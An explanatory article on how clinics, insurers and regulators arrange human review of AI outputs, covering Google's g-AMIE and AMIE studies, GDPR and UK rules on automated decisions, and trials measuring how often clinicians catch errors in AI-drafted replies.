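A clinic, insurer or shop that wants people to check its AI has to decide which cases reviewers see, whether they see them before or after the consumer does, and whether they see the evidence or only the AI's conclusion. A reviewer can't catch an error in a case they never see, and will struggle to catch one without seeing what the consumer said.

### Common forms of human check

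The strictest form is review before release, in which a person checks every case before the output reaches the consumer or takes effect. K Health, which runs an online primary care service, works this way, according to *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Its chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but a clinician reads the transcript and deals with the patient, and nobody gets a prescription without a physician's review. This check can stop any error the reviewer notices, but it makes patients wait, and the company needs more clinicians as it takes on more patients.

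A general practitioner has to rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. If the patient sees a reply before the doctor does, they could act on it within those 15 minutes.

With escalation, the AI handles cases alone and passes on only those that meet a set condition. ASHABot, for example, answers questions from community health workers in India and sends any it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This form is weak because it relies on the software to recognise when a case needs a person. If an AI wrongly classes a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis as able to wait, it will not escalate the case.

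A second model can detect dangers that the first one misses. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, uses one to check conversations with an AI coach that its clients use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw about 350,000 of these conversations over ten months. While the coach writes its reply, a separate model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If it detects a serious risk, the system pauses the conversation without waiting for the client's therapist, displays a crisis line and alerts the therapist, who decides whether to switch the coach back on.

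Review after the fact mainly protects later consumers, because it comes too late for the consumer whose case revealed the error unless someone can still correct it. At Grow Therapy, another model scores every finished conversation. Clinicians start with safety alerts, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of the rest.

The clinicians found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. They also found that the coach sided with clients in quarrels with other people, and did so more as a conversation went on. The company adjusted the safety model's thresholds and let the coach see less of the earlier conversation. A reviewer who approved one reply at a time could easily have missed the coach's bias, because each reply might have looked merely sympathetic.

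Scult and colleagues report that clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate they found in unflagged ones. Flagging is therefore a good way to use clinicians' time, but it can still miss most of the problems. Suppose the software flags 500 of 10,000 conversations, and 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the others have problems. Then 100 flagged conversations and 475 unflagged ones have problems. A company that read only the flagged conversations would miss more than four-fifths of those with problems.

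Random sampling is good at finding common errors and bad at finding rare ones. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A reviewer who reads 100 cases has a 63% chance of seeing a fault that affects one case in 100, but less than a 10% chance if it affects one in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault, the company would need to review about 3,000 cases, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Sampling is therefore much better suited to checking small refunds than drug doses.

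Scult and colleagues oppose having clinicians review every output, arguing that people are poor at watching for rare errors. All five authors work for, advise or collaborate with Grow Therapy, and they did not test their system against one in which clinicians read everything. Their argument is also easier to accept for this product than for many others, because the company instructs its coach not to diagnose, recommend medicines or change a treatment plan, and clients already have a therapist. If an AI told patients which drug to take, a single error could do serious harm before anyone sampled the conversation.

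### How g-AMIE divides the work

Google designed g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE", after the company's medical AI) to let an AI interview the patient while a physician decides what to tell them. The physician reviews each case after the interview, at a convenient time. Vedadi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Google, described the system in July 2025.

The system may not give individualised medical advice during the interview. Vedadi and colleagues define this as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change in lifestyle. A case goes through five steps:

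1. A dialogue agent asks about the patient's symptoms and history by text. It forms a list of possible diagnoses without revealing it, asks questions that help to tell them apart, and then summarises what the patient said and invites corrections.
2. A separate guardrail agent screens each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individual advice, it revises the reply, up to three times. The limit keeps the patient from waiting too long.
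3. A third agent writes a note in a format doctors already use, called SOAP. The note sets out what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and a proposed plan. The agent also drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the next steps.
4. The physician opens the case on a screen that Google designed with ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit every part of the note and the draft message, but not the transcript.
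5. The physician either approves the message or chooses to follow up with the patient directly.

The transcript is the most useful part of this screen for catching errors. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor who saw only the note would have had no sign that anything was missing. A caseworker who reads only an AI's summary of an asylum interview also has no sign when something is missing.

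The guardrail depends on what counts as individual advice, and people don't always agree on that. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE conversations for such advice, they agreed on only 80% of them. In the later trial, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings, which is tailored to the patient but hardly a treatment plan. When another patient asked whether the symptoms could be cancer, g-AMIE declined to discuss specific possibilities.

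Withholding advice can be dangerous. A strict reading of the definition would stop g-AMIE from telling a man with diabetic ketoacidosis to go to hospital, because that is a recommendation based on his symptoms. He would have to wait until a physician opened his case. A service that adopted this design should let the AI tell people immediately to seek emergency care, and require a physician's approval for everything else.

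### The simulated trial of g-AMIE

Google tested the design with actors who played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor played a scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician who had up to about five years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a draft message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases as overseers, without knowing whether a person or an AI had conducted the interview. Independent physicians rated the results.

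| Result | g-AMIE | Less experienced physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Correct diagnosis came first on the list, as scored by an AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |

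The raters did not think g-AMIE had definitely given advice in any of the 60 interviews, so the 10% in which it slipped were borderline cases. It also asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. But the comparison is unfair to the clinicians, because they had no training in withholding advice, which doctors rarely have to do, and they normally talk to patients instead of typing.

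Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a physician about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. This isn't a direct comparison, because the consultation time comes from an earlier study. A spoken appointment might also be quicker than a typed one, which would make the saving smaller. Overseers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer.

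The overseers' edits improved diagnostic quality in only 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in the other 43. Their edits helped the human clinicians more often, improving the diagnoses in 20% of the physicians' cases and about 17% of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Emanuel and Baker-Butler expect this pattern once an AI outperforms its reviewer.

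The overseers may have been more useful than the decline suggests. Their edits tended to improve the recommendations for follow-up care, and they consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or got wrong. Many edits added a warning or a more urgent level of care, which a score for diagnostic quality doesn't measure. Nobody had trained the overseers for the task, and some of the decline may also be regression towards the mean, since the best drafts have the most room to get worse.

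Even so, the 93.3% acceptance rate shows how often overseers were willing to send a message, but it is little indication of whether they should have. The independent physicians approved of the overseer's decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. They thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases, and that there was too little information in 6.7%. These raters may have been too strict or had different habits, but if experienced doctors disagree this often with a colleague's approval, that approval is weak evidence that a message is right.

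The design also limited the overseers, who said in interviews afterwards that they lacked flexible ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. An overseer with one question for the patient shouldn't have to choose between approving a doubtful message and starting a new consultation. A button that sends the question to the patient and holds the draft would be a simple improvement.

### AMIE with real patients

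In March 2026, Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), a study of AMIE with 100 real patients. The arrangement was very different from g-AMIE's. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE told them directly which diagnoses were possible, but presented these as matters to discuss with their clinician.

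A physician watched every conversation live over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician had to stop the conversation if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused the patient serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient then saw a different clinician, who was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

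The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they spoke to patients about the content three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. Another clarified when a patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Counting only stopped conversations would leave out all three remarks, two of which concerned urgency, where a chatbot's mistakes can do the most harm.

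A hundred conversations are also too few to rule out a rare danger. If 3% of AMIE's conversations needed to be stopped, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The study excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. Patients knew a doctor was watching, so they may have been less likely to test the system or argue with it.

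The screening missed two people who began a chat. They had given the clinic a different reason for their visit but turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern. A service that escalates cases based on the reason patients give when booking would miss such cases too.

The written handover was less reliable than the live supervision. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 appointments and reported that for 16 of them they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. Research staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records. The missed reading did limited harm because the clinician was about to examine the patient anyway. If the clinician's only job had been to check AMIE's advice, more than a quarter of these cases would have gone unchecked.

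AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' overall, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine patients and read their records.

During the conversation, live supervision protects patients better than g-AMIE's later review because the doctor can step in straight away. But a doctor who watches an entire chat saves no time, so live supervision is a way to test an AI safely, not to run a cheap service. The study had no comparison group, and Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) accept in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that it can't show how much AMIE improves on ordinary care.

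A larger trial may help to answer that question. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced that Google and the healthcare provider Included Health would run a randomised study across the United States, comparing AI in online care with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described the study as ongoing.

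### Services that advertise a doctor's supervision

Companies already sell medical AI with some clinician involvement. Counsel Health offers "physician-supervised" AI that health plans and apps such as Oura can build into their own products (Pennic, 2026, *Counsel Health Launches Counsel Studio to Bring Physician-Supervised Medical AI*). Hims & Hers, which sells treatments online, has extended its AI to weight-loss customers and advertises "clinical escalation" (Pennic, 2026, *Hims Launches AI-Native Weight Loss Care Platform Featuring Closed-Loop Action Engine*).

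A customer can't tell from the word "supervised" whether a doctor approves each answer, takes over when software raises an alert, or reads a few conversations a month. These arrangements offer very different protection to someone asking whether to double a dose. "Escalation" is a little more specific, but the protection it offers depends on which events trigger it and how quickly a clinician responds. A company should state the triggers and the response time before the customer relies on the advice.

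In legal services, it can also be unclear whether a person has checked a particular document. Once Garfield, an English AI law firm, moves from checking every document to checking samples, a client who assumes that a solicitor has read her claim form may be wrong.

### When the law counts a decision as human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits which decisions institutions may leave entirely to software. It covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that change a person's legal position or affect them about as seriously. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the refusal of a social benefit and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples. A shop's refusal to refund a pair of shoes probably has too small an effect to be covered.

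A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token review. A European insurer would struggle to meet that standard if its doctors signed refusals as quickly as Cigna's reportedly did.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The scoring company then has to comply with Article 22, even though a bank makes the final choice about the loan.

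The same reasoning could apply to other kinds of claims. Suppose a European insurer pays another firm to predict how many days of rehabilitation each patient needs, and the insurer's staff almost always stop paying on the predicted day. The prediction could then count as the decision, even though an employee signs each letter. The ruling concerned credit, so a court would still have to agree that its reasoning extends to insurance. But the ruling suggests that regulators should check how often staff depart from the software's output, as well as who signs the letter.

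Article 22 allows an institution to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data are allowed only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. An insurer might therefore be allowed to let software refuse a claim for a stolen bicycle, with a person available on request, but would find it much harder to justify refusing a claim for a medical scan this way.

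Breaking these rules can lead to large fines. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a case about automated decisions to disconnect drivers from its platform, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

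The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Institutions may now generally make significant decisions by machine if they provide safeguards. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Decisions based on health data and other especially sensitive information remain restricted.

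The Act also defines the boundary. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what would count as meaningful. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
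- have the training to understand how the system works and where it fails;
- take into account the relevant facts behind the decision.

The person has to do this for every decision, before the institution applies it. Someone who only designed the system or typed in the data doesn't count, and the ICO expects a record of how the reviewer took part. The common forms of check would fare differently under this test:

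| Form of check | Would it make the decision human? |
|---|---|
| Review before release | Yes, if the reviewer considers the facts and can change the outcome |
| Escalation | Only in the cases that a person goes on to decide |
| Review after the fact | No, because the decision has already taken effect |
| Sampling | No, except for any sampled case that a person reviews before the decision takes effect |

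A process like g-AMIE's would probably pass, because the physician can read the transcript and change the message before it goes out. Its weak point would be training, since the trial's overseers received none. Grow Therapy's later checks would not pass, though this matters only if the coach makes significant decisions. The test also covers favourable decisions, as the ICO lists approving a visa or benefit alongside refusing one, but the British rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), refer to an "adverse legal effect".

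The ICO's test measures whether a person took part in a decision, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the person improved the result. An overseer who read the whole transcript and then replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one would still count as meaningfully involved. The test is still useful for consumers who want someone to consider circumstances the rules don't cover, because it requires the reviewer to have the authority to act on them.

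These laws apply less clearly to AI advisors that work for the consumer. The ICO defines "decision" broadly, as a conclusion that may influence what happens next, and it includes effects on health. But its examples mostly concern institutions that grant or refuse something, such as access to treatment. It is unclear whether a chatbot that tells a sick man to wait until morning has legally made a decision about him, even if he stays home because of it.

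The British details may still change. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as "forthcoming". The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO has also asked companies for evidence about AI agents, which will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

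Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The article doesn't generally require a person to make each decision, so a company could satisfy it and still break Article 22 of the GDPR.

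The EU has postponed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing visa and asylum applications, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

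## How often reviewers catch the errors in AI drafts

A human check protects a consumer only if the reviewer notices that the draft is wrong. Much of the research on this concerns messages that patients send through a clinic's online portal, where AI drafts a reply and a clinician decides what to send. More than 100 health systems use AI this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

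### Errors planted in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in AI drafts in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) in a child as if the child had a stomach bug.

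PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians (65%) missed the error in each of four faulty drafts. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician fixed all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least a fifth must have edited it but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked the content.

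Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. A clinic that judged the system by its doctors' opinions would have found nothing wrong.

The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate because the study included only 20 physicians and four errors. No group answered the same messages without drafts, so the study doesn't show how many physicians would have missed the child's DKA on their own. Biro and colleagues suspect that the accurate drafts made physicians less watchful. If they are right, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves and errors become rarer.

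### How clinicians use drafts at work

At work, clinicians can ignore a draft and often do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 staff at a large New York health system. The staff started from the AI's draft 19.4% of the time. Those replies took a median of 331 seconds, versus 355 for replies written from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

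A clinician who saves 24 seconds on one message in five loses all that time by spending more than six seconds on each of the other four drafts. The software also wrote drafts for messages that needed no answer. About 80% of the messages received no reply, but each had a draft that someone might stop to read.

Physicians at a Dutch university hospital were more willing to use the drafts but replied no faster. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found that the physicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, though only 43% of those replies kept a tenth or more of the AI's wording. Physicians who kept that much wrote faster but took longer to begin, presumably because they were reading the draft. Their median total time was 153 seconds, compared with 157 for a blank reply, a difference that could easily be chance. Bootsma-Robroeks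 and colleagues interpret this pattern of use as a sign that the drafts are safe, but they didn't count the errors in the replies that patients received.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including some that tested AI drafts in live use. In one live pilot, clinicians took as long as before but reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion. In another, clinicians spent longer reading and wrote longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI drafts and also found inconsistent time savings and a near-universal need for editing.

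In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians discarded most drafts and used only 2.6% with little or no editing. That doesn't necessarily show they were more careful than the physicians in Biro's test, because discarding drafts protects patients only if the bad ones are among those discarded. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied real drafts at Stanford in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*. By an AI checker's count, the drafts that clinicians used had fewer errors than the rest, but subtle omissions were slightly more common in them. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing.

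Doctors often make only light changes to AI-written notes of their patients' visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that they changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched. Some of those notes may have been fine as they were, so the amount of editing can't show whether a draft was good or the doctor read it carelessly.

### What the Dartmouth study measured

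Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (July 2026) reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. It cites a study of 146,000 conversations on a patient portal "that uses AI to draft responses".

The paper behind the announcement gives a different account. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 patient messages that clinicians had answered themselves. They set aside 144,000 to train AI models and drew test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest. The hospital network didn't allow them to use their models on live messages, so they estimated how much editing the drafts would need and did not measure how long any doctor spent on it. Dartmouth acknowledges that actual editing time still has to be studied.

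For the estimate, an AI judge compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. On 100 partly synthetic messages, the best models would have reduced this editing by 25% to 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced it by only 24%. Competent clinicians evidently answer the same message differently, so much of the editing would reflect personal judgement and style rather than correct errors.

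The paper has more useful evidence on what the drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, but a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checked only whether the AI's sentence was true could have approved it.

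### Trials in which doctors received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects doctors from faulty AI advice. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

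Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the gap in the faulty cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none.

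Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

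Reviewers do much better in some other settings. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108, since they might have got some of those wrong without AI too. *For the record* also cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

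The evidence available to reviewers may explain part of the difference. A pathologist can look at the tissue, and someone correcting a dictated note may have the recording or remember the conversation. A doctor reading a plausible reply to a short message has little to check it against except their own judgement, which the reply may already have influenced. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in how often the AI was wrong and in whether researchers planted the errors.

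All of these trials involved medical staff. For lawyers, the main evidence is the invented citations in court filings they signed. These can't be used to calculate a catch rate because nobody knows how many other invented citations lawyers removed before filing. Evidence on claims staff comes mostly from lawsuits and journalism, such as the reported 1.2-second reviews at Cigna.

### When a check adds more errors than it removes

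Three numbers determine how many errors are left after a review:

remaining error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × h

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the reviewer's catch rate and h is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. The values in this table are illustrative, though the catch rate of one-third matches the result of Biro's test.

| Wrong drafts (e) | Errors caught (c) | Good drafts spoiled (h) | Wrong after review |
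|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | One-third | 0% | 3.3% |
| 5% | One-third | 2% | 5.2% |
| 5% | Two-thirds | 2% | 3.6% |
| 1% | Two-thirds | 2% | 2.3% |

In the second row, the check leaves patients slightly worse off than if nobody had reviewed the drafts. With these values of e and c, the check stops helping once the reviewer spoils more than about 1.75% of the good drafts. In the last row, the reviewer is much better, but the AI is so accurate that the check more than doubles the number of errors.

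In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

By the study's counts, the AI alone would have done better still. It was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those 92, again about a third. But they also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right, so h was 10.4%. The formula gives a remaining error of 17.4%, compared with 29.2% for the physicians alone and 12.5% for the AI alone.

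The physicians in this study had already committed to an answer, and most of the 67 errors came from sticking with it. A doctor who edits a finished letter would probably spoil fewer good answers, though overseers in Google's g-AMIE trial lowered the diagnostic quality of 21.7% of its cases. Exam questions also have one correct answer, while a reply to a patient can contain a harmless error. The result is a reason to measure h as well as c. To measure both, a clinic has to keep the original drafts and have someone else judge the changes.

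### Rules that make a flawed system look safe

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks weak review can do harm even when reviewers introduce no errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can buy a system it could not otherwise have defended, and answer criticism by pointing to the official who signs each decision.

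Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the system.

His argument fits an insurer that adds a doctor's signature to software-generated refusals, or a health app that advertises "physician-supervised" advice without explaining what the physician does. But a defender of oversight rules could reply that the evidence is more mixed than he suggests. Pathologists and people correcting dictated notes seem to catch errors reasonably well, so the sensible response may be to improve weak checks.

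Another reply is that without a rule requiring human review, the institution might use the same software unchecked. Catching a third of the errors is better than catching none, as long as reviewers don't introduce too many of their own. Green's proposal avoids this problem only if someone can stop the institution from using a system that fails the test. A government can impose that condition more easily on its own agencies than on a company whose chatbot already answers millions of people.

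In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human, such as a reviewer, can take the blame even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. Elish drew on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

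A doctor who approves the reply about the child's "stomach bug" could be in that position. The clinic chose the software, decided how many messages the doctor would handle and displayed a confidently worded draft beside each one, but the doctor's name would be on the reply if the child died. The nearest human can also be the consumer. A visa applicant who signs a form that an AI filled in may face a ban of several years for the AI's mistake.

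One reply to Elish is that the doctor did have control, because they could have read the child's symptoms and rejected the draft. People may also take more care when they expect to answer for a decision, as Parsons and Rodman argue. Both points are fair if the reviewer has enough time and information, but much weaker if a clinic expects a decision every few seconds. The law could hold the doctor responsible for careless reading and the clinic responsible for the workload and the software.

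### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Planted test errors.** A clinic can insert faulty drafts into its reviewers' ordinary work, as airport security does when it adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage. If a reviewer approves one of these drafts, the software must block it from reaching a patient. Biro's test shows that this method can reveal a problem reviewers don't notice. It didn't examine whether regular planted errors make reviewers more careful.

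The method needs a fair number of errors to assess an individual reviewer. If a reviewer catches 10 of 30, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. Thirty errors are therefore enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank colleagues. The clinic should plant omissions as well as wrong facts, and include good drafts to measure how often reviewers make them worse.

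**Judging before seeing the draft.** *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 American physicians did better if they formed an opinion before seeing an AI's analysis, which should make a reviewer harder to mislead. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75% overall.

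This doesn't settle the question for faulty drafts, because the AI in the trial scored 87% on its own and the researchers planted no errors, so its influence usually helped. Judging first isn't enough protection, though. In Chanda's study, where everyone answered first, physicians still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they had been right and the AI wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that a physician's answer can influence the AI. When the AI received the physician's answer along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should therefore collect both before sharing either one.

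For messages on which clinicians disagree, Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that the software could propose a type of content, such as a question about symptoms, and leave the wording to the clinician. The clinician would then have no finished reply to accept, but would have to type more than with a full draft.

Links to source text let a reviewer check where a statement came from. In Chanda's study, the AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question found that at least one source supported the answer, and 65.8% of the time when they found no support.

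The links also made wrong answers more convincing. When physicians had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no source that supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign the links at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference.

CORA, the AI in that study, linked to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. A link to the patient's own message or medical record lets the reviewer check whether the draft fits that patient. This would have helped with a draft that misquoted a dose. It would have helped less with the child with DKA, because the draft left out the danger and so had no sentence to attach a link to. To catch omissions, the reviewer has to read the whole message.

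Limiting the number of drafts per hour gives reviewers time to read them. None of these studies varied the workload, so its effect on how many errors reviewers catch is unknown. Extra time alone may not be enough. In the Pakistani trial, physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and the faulty advice still misled them.

A limit on how many drafts a clinician reviews per hour can at least prevent the worst conditions. At the Dutch hospital's pace of about two and a half minutes per message, a clinician could handle roughly 23 in an hour, so a clinic that expected 100 would be asking clinicians to approve drafts without properly checking them. The clinic could also reduce the load by generating fewer drafts. The New York system, for example, could have started by skipping drafts for messages that nobody was going to answer.

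**A second AI check** has the most direct support of these remedies. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw a traffic light and an accuracy score for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from different families. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. They had also been told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light.

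Chen and colleagues tested an AI checker on 100 real drafts in which a physician had labelled the errors. On its own, the checker found 29% of these errors. When it could also see up to five earlier replies to similar messages, it found 58%. But only 44% of its flags matched an error on the physician's list. The researchers had chosen half of the sample from drafts that an AI had flagged, so a larger share of the checker's flags would probably be false in ordinary use.

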